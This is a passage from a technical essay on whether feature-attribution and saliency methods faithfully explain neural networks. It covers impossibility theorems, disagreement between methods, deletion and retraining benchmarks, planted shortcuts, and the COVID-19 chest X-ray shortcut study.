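Even with a sensible baseline, a high positive score for fat cells may not show whether a little more fat would push the prediction further towards diabetes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that inferences of this kind can be no better than guessing.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever one model is the sum of two others, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to include functions made of many straight pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

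Two models with a single feature can show this. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is the straight line $h(x)=x$. Model B rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.5 at $x=0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at $x=1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the score alone must make the same prediction for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

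The same construction works for any score. You can draw any curve near the input, then bend it further away so that the difference from the baseline matches the score. For many features, you can add up one such curve per feature, because linearity lets you treat each feature separately.

Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether raising a feature raises the output. Let $q_1$ be the rate at which they say yes when the answer is yes, and $q_0$ the rate at which they say no when it is no. For the least favourable models in the class, the theorem gives

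$$q_1+q_0\le 1.$$

A person who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time, at random, gets 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like model B. But the methods also performed close to random guessing in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem doesn't cover models known to be linear, for which the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient is 1 for one of the two models above and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them.

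Anyone who can run the model has an even simpler option, which is to raise the feature slightly and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated evaluation once the question is precise. The score of 1 correctly gives the difference from the baseline, and the mistake was to use it as a slope.

### How much one explanation rules out

The gradient gives the correct slope, but only at one point. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a reader can learn about the rest of the model from an explanation at a single input $x_0$.

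Say the reader knows beforehand that the model belongs to some set of functions. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ narrows the set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions with that output there. Learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also have the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

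Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An explanation may rule out many functions and still fail this test if the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the original set could.

By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, because the model's output can have the stated slope at $x_0$ and change direction sharply at a point very close to it. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative under the same assumption, and SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth.

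Explanations become more informative when we know more about the model. If the second derivative of a one-feature model never exceeds $C$ in size, then after a step of length $t$ the output is within $Ct^2/2$ of what the gradient predicts. Suppose the slope is 3 and the step is 0.1, so the predicted change is 0.3. With $C=2$, the error is at most 0.01. With $C=200$, it could be as large as 1, and the output might go down. Similarly, SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees, and counterfactuals become informative for models whose output can't change faster than some known rate. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

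Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances current local explanations are "meaningless". That goes too far for a scientist who has the model and can compute the explanation at a hundred nearby inputs, but it is closer to the truth for someone who sees a single map in a paper and isn't told how quickly it changes with the input.

### Equally good models

Retraining the model can also change the explanation. Suppose two genes always have the same activity in the data, and the quantity to predict equals that activity. The model $h=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ then predicts perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. With a baseline of 0 and both genes at 1, the interventional Shapley values are $(w_1,w_2)$. They might be (1, 0) after one training run and (0, 1) after another, and (2, −1) would also fit. Each pair of values is faithful to its own model, but the data determine only their sum.

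*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem. When features are collinear (close to linear functions of one another), equally good models can rank them differently. No ranking can then match every model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. In the two-gene example, a ranking that matches (1, 0) has to be reversed to match (0, 1). The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many trained models and leave features within a correlated group unranked.

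Averaging makes the result stable, but a biologist can't tell from (½, ½) which gene matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error from non-identifiability for this reason. A thousand training runs would give a precise average, but the two genes would be just as hard to tell apart. Only data in which their activities differ could help. The paper suggests restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by preferring the one that uses the fewest genes. That produces a single answer, but the answer depends on the preference as well as the data.

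It may be better to score correlated features as a group than to split the credit among them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores avoid the problem. In the example, the pair of genes gets a score of 1 no matter how training divides the weights.

### How people settle disagreements

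For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

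One of the team's networks predicted from seven features whether a criminal defendant would be rated at high risk of reoffending. The team applied six explanation methods to it and compared how each pair of methods ranked the features. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels.

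Much of this disagreement follows from how the methods work. For the defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including these four, all fit a simple approximation to the model. They differ only in the neighbourhood they fit it to and how they measure its error, but because of those differences they should not be expected to give the same answer.

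Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and industry pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 33% of cases, the reason was that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent. In 32%, one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and in 23%, the participant thought of LIME and SHAP as the methods for tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence of which explanation described the network. Choosing by intuition is especially bad for science because it discards the explanations from which the scientist might have learned something new.

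Of the 14 people in the paper who answered about their daily work, seven settled disagreements between explanations with an arbitrary rule of thumb, five had no way of settling them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The first two groups make up the 86% that the paper reports, but the sample is too small to show how common these responses are.

Agreement between explanation methods does not by itself show that an explanation is correct. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, found that the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME in ordinary photographs often overlapped by less than 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical regions. They reasonably treat agreement as a sign that a result is stable, but say it isn't ground truth. Two methods may agree only because they share a baseline. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods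 a goal of training, with a strength that developers can adjust. Developers can therefore get agreement by changing the model, without any new evidence about which method to trust.

### Keeping the map that fits

A researcher who can choose freely among methods can usually find a map that matches expectations. Suppose a team expects islets to matter and ranks five tissue structures by their attribution. If the ranking were random, islets would come first one time in five. With six independent rankings, the chance that at least one puts islets first is

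$$1-0.8^6\approx 0.74.$$

Related methods tend to agree, so six methods might give only three independent rankings, but the chance would still be 0.49. The team could make this mistake in good faith, by believing that the method that found the islets is the one that worked.

Researchers can also influence the explanation by choosing which model to explain. *X Hacking* (2024) takes its name from p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The paper used standard software to train and compare many models automatically, then picked those with acceptable accuracy whose SHAP values supported a desired story. This worked on familiar real-world datasets with a limited computing budget, though some datasets were more vulnerable than others. A targeted search can also look for accuracy and the desired explanation at once.

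A model's explanation can be wrong even when its predictions are good, because the explanation can change while the predictions stay the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers altered images so that the attribution map changed arbitrarily but the network's output did not. Other researchers have shown that whoever supplies a model can manipulate its LIME and SHAP explanations.

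### Choosing before looking

The best protection is to write down the question, including the comparison, before making any maps. "Which regions matter?" is too vague. "Which regions made the network predict a warmer world for 2022 than for 1850–1880?" calls for integrated gradients or SHAP with the 1850–1880 average as the baseline. "Would slightly more fat raise the predicted probability of diabetes?" calls for the gradient, or for rerunning the model with a different amount of fat. Preregistering the plan in a dated public record lets readers check that the researchers chose the question before making the maps.

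The team should then report every method and baseline it tried, including those that gave unwelcome results, and state which question each one addresses. This makes disagreements easier to interpret. If the gradient and integrated gradients differ, the network's response may simply be curved. If integrated gradients and SHAP differ despite using the same baseline, the team should look for interactions between features or a poor approximation in one of the methods.

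Finally, the team should train the network several times from different random seeds and show the results for every run. An average of 40% of attribution on islets is a stable result if ten equally accurate networks range from 38% to 42%, but not if they range from 5% to 75%. If the range is that wide, the team could check whether the total for islets and the surrounding fat is more stable and, if so, make its claim about the two together. Retraining doesn't replace the comparison with null models.

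Nor does a narrow range test choices that all the runs share, such as a black baseline.

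## Testing an explanation against a known answer

Two of the 14 people who told Krishna and colleagues how they settle disagreements between explanations proposed measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare a map with, so they either change the parts of the input that the map marks as important and see how the output changes, or build data for which they know the answer in advance.

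### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the pixels that the explanation map scores highest, a few at a time, and records the network's output after each step. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the output curve is a good score. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

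A deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, so deletion tests also depend on the choice of baseline. Take the linear model $h=3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 5), where the output is 8. If deleting a feature means setting it to zero, deleting $x_2$ changes the output by 5 and deleting $x_1$ changes it by 3. The best map therefore ranks $x_2$ first, as gradient times input does. If deleting a feature means adding random noise to it, the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to $x_1$ as when added to $x_2$, so the best map is the plain gradient.

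Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, derive a split of this kind for linear models in general. With zeros as the fill, the methods that rank highest include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, which scores a feature by blanking it alone. The gradient and SmoothGrad rank highest with added noise. The paper also reports deletion tests of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, in which the ranking again depended heavily on the fill.

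Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but this was because the test mostly measured how soon a map restored something recognisable. Methods earned 80% of their score while the images were still unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues found that none of the common fills they tried both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data. With most of these fills, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the image contained nothing but fill. They propose designing a fill for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive, which improves the trade-off.

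Deletion and insertion can also rank different methods first, as they do with two variants of integrated gradients in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024). Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that researchers calculate such scores in different ways, that these differences affect the results, and that the scores can be statistically unreliable. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns concluded from a series of experiments in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (2025) that existing evaluations don't compare saliency methods fairly or meaningfully, because each relies on its own implicit assumptions. They also found that the maps provide too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes, or the effect of modifying an image.

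### Retraining after deletion

A network may fail on a damaged image simply because it has never seen one like it, which is known as the out-of-distribution problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so most of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy must have come from its unfamiliarity with such images.

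Their remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain). For each attribution method, they deleted the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained five new networks on each modified dataset, and measured accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, accuracy should drop sharply even after retraining. They compared 18 methods with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and an edge detector, on three image datasets.

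The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these did better.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. The test uses what the paper calls the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. When features were removed in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. The paper presents this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

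The formula for their data suggests another reading. All 16 features contained a shared noise term, and a least-squares model will use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. For example, if $x_1=z+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise, then the model $x_1-x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. This model depends on $x_2$ as much as on $x_1$, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label. The "worst" ranking may therefore have been partly faithful to the original model, in which case its good score on the test without retraining would have been correct.

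Because ROAR retrains the model, its scores depend on the data as well as on what the original network used. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and the original model is $h=x_1+0.1x_3$. A faithful map assigns most of the importance to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. When ROAR deletes $x_1$, the retrained model uses $x_2$ instead, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A map that wrongly ranks $x_3$ first scores better, because no other feature can replace $x_3$.

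Hooker and colleagues knew about this limitation. They delete features at several levels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of a feature is deleted. But a faithful map gives a score of zero to a copy the model doesn't use, so that copy will be among the last features deleted.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) objects that retraining tests such as ROAR don't directly assess the explanation of a particular case, which may matter more to a scientist with one striking map.

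### Information that survives deletion

The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then classify every image correctly from the position of the blank patch.

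Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask (the set of deleted pixels) and $x'$ for the image after deletion and filling. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split what the new network can learn about the class into three parts:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first part is the information that the remaining pixels give about the class once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. In the left-or-right task, it is zero. The second part is 1 bit when both sides are equally common, because the mask alone reveals the class. The last part is zero because the filled image shows where the mask is. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the map found the object. The shape of a random mask doesn't reveal the class, so the random control in ROAR had an advantage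 over any method that outlines objects.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gap by interpolation with added noise, so that the mask is hard to see. This let them skip retraining without changing the results much, which cut computation by up to 99%. The rankings also agreed more closely between deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this fill works only for images. A table of blood tests has no neighbouring pixels from which to fill a gap. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes another way to avoid retraining, which is to delete a limited number of features at random so that the input never becomes too unlike the training data.

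Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found another way ROAR can leak information about the correct class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with negative scores remain. Suppose stripes are strong evidence for "tiger" and weaker evidence for "tabby cat". In a photograph of a tiger, the stripes score highly and ROAR deletes them. In a photograph of a tabby, the stripes may count against the correct answer, so they get a negative score and remain. After deletion, only tabbies have stripes, so the retrained network can recognise them more easily than before.

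On three small image datasets, Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random results for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. To illustrate the cause, they deleted 90% of the pixels by the size of their integrated-gradients scores, ignoring the sign, and accuracy was 6% lower than after random deletion. This fits a result that Hooker and colleagues reported but did not explain, in which squaring the scores of the basic methods, which also removes the sign, made them perform slightly better than random.

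Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the last layer of the original network. Integrated gradients came first in this test on all three small datasets, but did no better than random on a larger transformer network. Cai and colleagues had expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds, and they count its wins as evidence for the test. This is partly circular, because the test is meant to find out whether that expectation is true. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels instead of deleting them, with full retraining, but this barely separated the methods.

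Integrated gradients' poor ROAR scores are therefore weak evidence that the method misdescribes a network. They are better evidence against the common inference that a map must have found the essential features because accuracy collapses when we blank out the pixels it highlights. Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy also collapsed when they blanked out random pixels.

### Building data with a known answer

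If researchers write the rule that generates the data, they know what each feature contributes. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this for climate. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells, and gave the cells the same correlations as in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate contributions,

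$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a continuous piecewise linear function that passes through zero at the cell's average temperature. With a baseline of zero, the correct score for cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. A network trained on 900,000 of the maps accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

For each of the 100,000 maps, the team correlated the attribution scores with the correct ones. The average correlation was about 0.8 for gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic rule for LRP. It was about zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad, as expected, because they measure slopes and the benchmark's answers are contributions. A common variant of LRP, which passes back only positive contributions, marked many important regions but mixed up their signs. In one example, it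 showed the Atlantic raising the prediction when the true contributions there lowered it.

The score of 0.8 depends on how well the models learned $F$ as well as on the explanation methods. The team also applied gradient times input to the linear regression, where the average correlation was only 0.55. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution to the output, so the explanations of the regression were perfectly faithful and the entire shortfall came from the regression's failure to learn $F$. In the terms of Oh and Jin's chain, the benchmark compares $g$ with $f$, so a fault in either link lowers the score.

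Mamalakis and colleagues used so much data to keep the network close to $F$, and they acknowledge that some gap remains. That gap could matter more than one would expect from the 99%. Neighbouring cells have similar temperatures, so a network can move credit between them with little loss of accuracy, as with the two genes that always have the same activity.

The sum also leaves out interactions between features. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all have the same correct answer when every feature contributes separately, so the benchmark can't show how they would divide credit between features that interact, as width and height do in the area of a rectangle. Higgs and colleagues' study of the Lorenz system includes interactions, because the variables in its equations multiply one another.

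*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the additive design to convolutional networks. Its images contain square and circular frames, and the label depends on which shape covers more area, so the correct attribution follows from that rule.

Chemists can build a similar test by labeling molecules according to whether they contain a benzene ring, and geneticists can build one by inserting a short binding sequence into random DNA. The designer then knows which atoms or bases determine the label, but not necessarily which ones the network uses. If every benzene ring in the training set happens to have a chlorine atom attached and no other molecule contains chlorine, the network can classify perfectly from the chlorine. A faithful map would then highlight the chlorine and fail the test. The designer has to rule this out, for example by testing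 the network on benzene rings without chlorine.

### Planting a shortcut

A scientist may want to know whether a map would expose a network that relies on something irrelevant. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such shortcuts in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, then trained a network on the result.

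They then checked that the network had learned to rely on the cue. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often it switched to the class with the cue. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time. Normal networks switched less than 10% of the time. This check changes the input and needs no attribution map.

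Adebayo and colleagues compared the map for each tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They measured the similarity with SSIM, which was also used in the randomisation tests. The first number in each cell below is for the network that relied on the tag, and it should be high. The second is for the normal network, where a high value is a false alarm.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
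|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag even when the network ignores it, so the first numbers alone don't show that the maps reveal what the network uses. For the dogs, the gradient's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network did not use the tag. This may be partly because a tag has sharp edges. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

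Adebayo and colleagues worried most about users who don't know about the shortcut and look only at images without it. They compared the two networks' maps for hand X-rays without the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, though, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. That difference wouldn't help much, because the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

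*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but to make this comparison a team would still need a network it knew was free of the shortcut.

TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but missed the blur even then. When the user tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the results for the two networks were statistically indistinguishable.

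Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that the model might rely on a shortcut. Those who didn't know gave the shortcut model a median of 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected the model, with a median of 2.

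*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, had earlier reported a similarly poor result for saliency maps. Its experiment used networks that relied much more on an image than on the caption printed over it. Fifty people judged from the maps which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

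Shortcuts that appear in only some images are even easier to miss. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) mentions a well-known photograph collection in which about 20% of the horse pictures used for training had a watermark. Someone who inspects the maps for five random horse pictures has a $0.8^5\approx 33\%$ chance of seeing no watermark. If only 1% had one, someone who inspected 100 maps would still miss it 37% of the time.

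Maps are more useful once the user suspects a particular cue. The user can then choose images that contain the cue and compute maps for the associated class, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. At that point it's also easy to add or remove the cue and see whether the prediction changes, which avoids the false alarms in the table.

### Agreement with an expert's outline

Real medical images have no planted answer, so researchers often use an expert's annotations instead. In studies of chest X-rays, radiologists outline the abnormality, and researchers measure how much of the outlined area the saliency map covers, or whether the map's highest point falls inside it. Both measure plausibility, which is how well the map matches where a radiologist would look. The network may rely on other parts of the image.

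Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a hospital tag. A faithful map highlights the tag and gets an overlap of zero, while a method that always highlights the lungs gets a high overlap. Ranking methods by overlap would therefore favour the second method, which would be more dangerous to use because it hides the network's reliance on the tag.

Overlap between a saliency map and a radiologist's outline of an abnormality is high when the network relies on the abnormality and the map is faithful, but it can also be high because abnormalities tend to appear in the same part of the chest. A team can estimate the effect of location by scoring one fixed map, such as the average of all the radiologists' outlines, on every image. If a saliency method doesn't score higher than the fixed map, its overlap provides no evidence about individual patients. Low overlap is ambiguous too, because the network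 may rely on something other than the abnormality or the map may be unfaithful.

The team can use the outline to test whether a map is faithful if it first shows, without using a map, that the network depends on the outlined region. For example, it could replace the abnormality with realistic healthy tissue and check that the prediction changes, then make equally large replacements elsewhere and check that the prediction stays the same.

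### How much a result on artificial data counts

One objection to all planted answers is that nature is messier. Real tissue has no tag in the corner, and the climate isn't a sum of 458 independent terms. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, notes that researchers rarely have a ground truth for explanations and still debate whether one exists. Stating the comparison in the question settles part of that debate. For example, "How much does this cell contribute compared with its average temperature?" has a single answer in Mamalakis and colleagues' data.

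The objection weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. If a method can't find a large tag that the network demonstrably relies on, there is little reason to trust it to find a faint pattern in pancreatic tissue. Before blaming the method, though, the team has to check that the network learned the planted rule and that the method was meant to answer the question being asked. For example, the gradient's score of zero on the climate benchmark is a failure only if the team wanted to measure contributions.

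Passing a test supports using the method on similar problems. The climate result shows that integrated gradients can roughly recover separate contributions from a network that is nearly perfectly accurate and was trained on abundant data. It doesn't show that the method works on a network trained on 75 donors, or for effects that depend on two structures at once.

Teams can narrow the gap by adding a known effect to their own data. Klein and colleagues, for instance, could copy their pancreas images, assign new labels at random, and edit the images in one class so that fat cells lie slightly closer to the islets. They would then retrain the network, confirm that it responds to the edit, and produce attribution maps with their usual method. Repeating this with smaller and smaller edits would show how strong an effect must be for the maps to show it. If the maps miss a 10-micrometre shift that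 the network is known to use, then the absence of a signal around the islets in the original network's maps is not evidence that it ignores differences of that size.

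## Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model can be wrong about nature

Suppose a team's network predicts well on new patients, and its attribution maps have passed every test of faithfulness. Oh and Jin argue that the team still cannot validly infer a claim about the disease from these results, however good the network and the maps are.

A reliability check compares a model's outputs with outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares an explanation with the model. Neither uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Suppose two models give the same outputs, but only one of them works the way nature does. They are equally reliable, and a correct explanation of each is equally faithful, so we can't tell from the two scores, even combined, which model is right about nature.

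Oh and Jin examine three cases. The first is a confound (a feature correlated with the diagnosis for reasons outside the disease) that no longer predicts the diagnosis at new hospitals. The second is a confound that predicts the diagnosis in every population researchers can test, and the third is a model that predicts perfectly.

### X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks the same way, taking positive and negative images from different sources, and investigated what the networks relied on. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two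 sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered two explanations other than shortcuts and found evidence against both. Simpler models had the same problem, which suggests that the networks' complexity was not the cause. The published images might also have shown unusually visible disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs. But the drop remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

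Networks trained on the Spanish images also failed when tested on the other set. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish images to contain fewer shortcuts, because the same research team had published both the positive and negative images, which came from the same region.

To see what the networks used, the team drew saliency maps with expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and laterality markers, the small labels that identify the left or right side of the body. In the map for one positive image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

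The team then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Going by the reported p-values, no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. The test used only one pair of images, so it shows how strongly a marker can affect a prediction but not how often it does.

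Shoulders tended to appear higher in the frame in the positive images. When the team moved the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57.

The maps had correctly identified things the networks relied on. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanations of this kind before they use such a model. Saliency maps seem to have done better here than in Adebayo and colleagues' tests with planted shortcuts, but the conditions were easier. The markers were visible in the images, the drop in performance had already raised suspicion, and the swap proved that the maps were right.

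The maps also highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs. To recognise the markers as a shortcut and the lungs as a sign of disease, people had to know where the images came from and how radiologists read them. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about fat cells near the islets of the pancreas, which is partly why that finding is interesting.

A model can be biased by its dataset even when its heat maps highlight the right organ. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux whose heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but their experiments still found bias from the choice of dataset. The obvious precaution is to test on an independent dataset, but *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis* found that only one of the 11 chest X-ray studies it examined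 had done so.

### Shortcuts that work everywhere

Testing at a new hospital exposes only the shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that the Spanish data had the same difference in patient positioning as their first collections. Networks could also detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not been trained on. If more men than women have the disease, a network can use sex as a shortcut at new hospitals too.

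DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared in the new data and shortcuts could explain some of the rest. They didn't measure how much of the rest shortcuts explained, so "a minority" is more a reasonable guess than a result.

Oh and Jin's second case is an idealised version of this problem. For example, one model might detect disease from the lungs and another from the patient's posture alone. In every available population, sick patients have one posture and healthy patients another.

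| Patient | Model that reads the lungs | Model that reads posture |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, usual posture of the sick | Positive | Positive |
| Healthy, usual posture of the healthy | Negative | Negative |
| Sick, usual posture of the healthy | Positive | Negative |

The models differ only on the third patient, and the data contain no such patient. Data from another thousand hospitals would only add more patients of the first two kinds. A researcher has to create the missing case by editing an image so that the lungs change and the posture doesn't, or find it in a ward where staff X-ray everybody in the same position. Both options require knowledge of the disease or the hospital that the model and its explanation don't provide.

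A faithful explanation would reveal that the second model relies on posture, which no accuracy score could do, but it can't establish that posture isn't part of the disease. Any doctor knows that it isn't, but it is harder to tell whether a feature of the pancreas is part of diabetes. Suppose surgeons tended to remove a different part of the organ from patients with diabetes, and that part naturally had more fat around its islets. A network could then predict diabetes from the fat, a faithful map would highlight it, and tests at other hospitals with the same surgical habits would confirm the result.

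Researchers can search a dataset for shortcuts they already suspect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "shortcut detectives", networks that respond to a particular property of an image, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays. Detectives for sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This suggests that sharpness and contrast aren't shortcuts in those three collections, but it doesn't rule out posture. To test for that, someone would first have to suspect it and train a detective for it.

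### Perfect predictions by another route

In the third case, the model uses no shortcut and agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Oh and Jin argue that an explanation of the model can still be wrong about how the phenomenon works, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

Take the area of a rectangle again. The area is width times height, but a network could compute it as

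$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2}{4},$$

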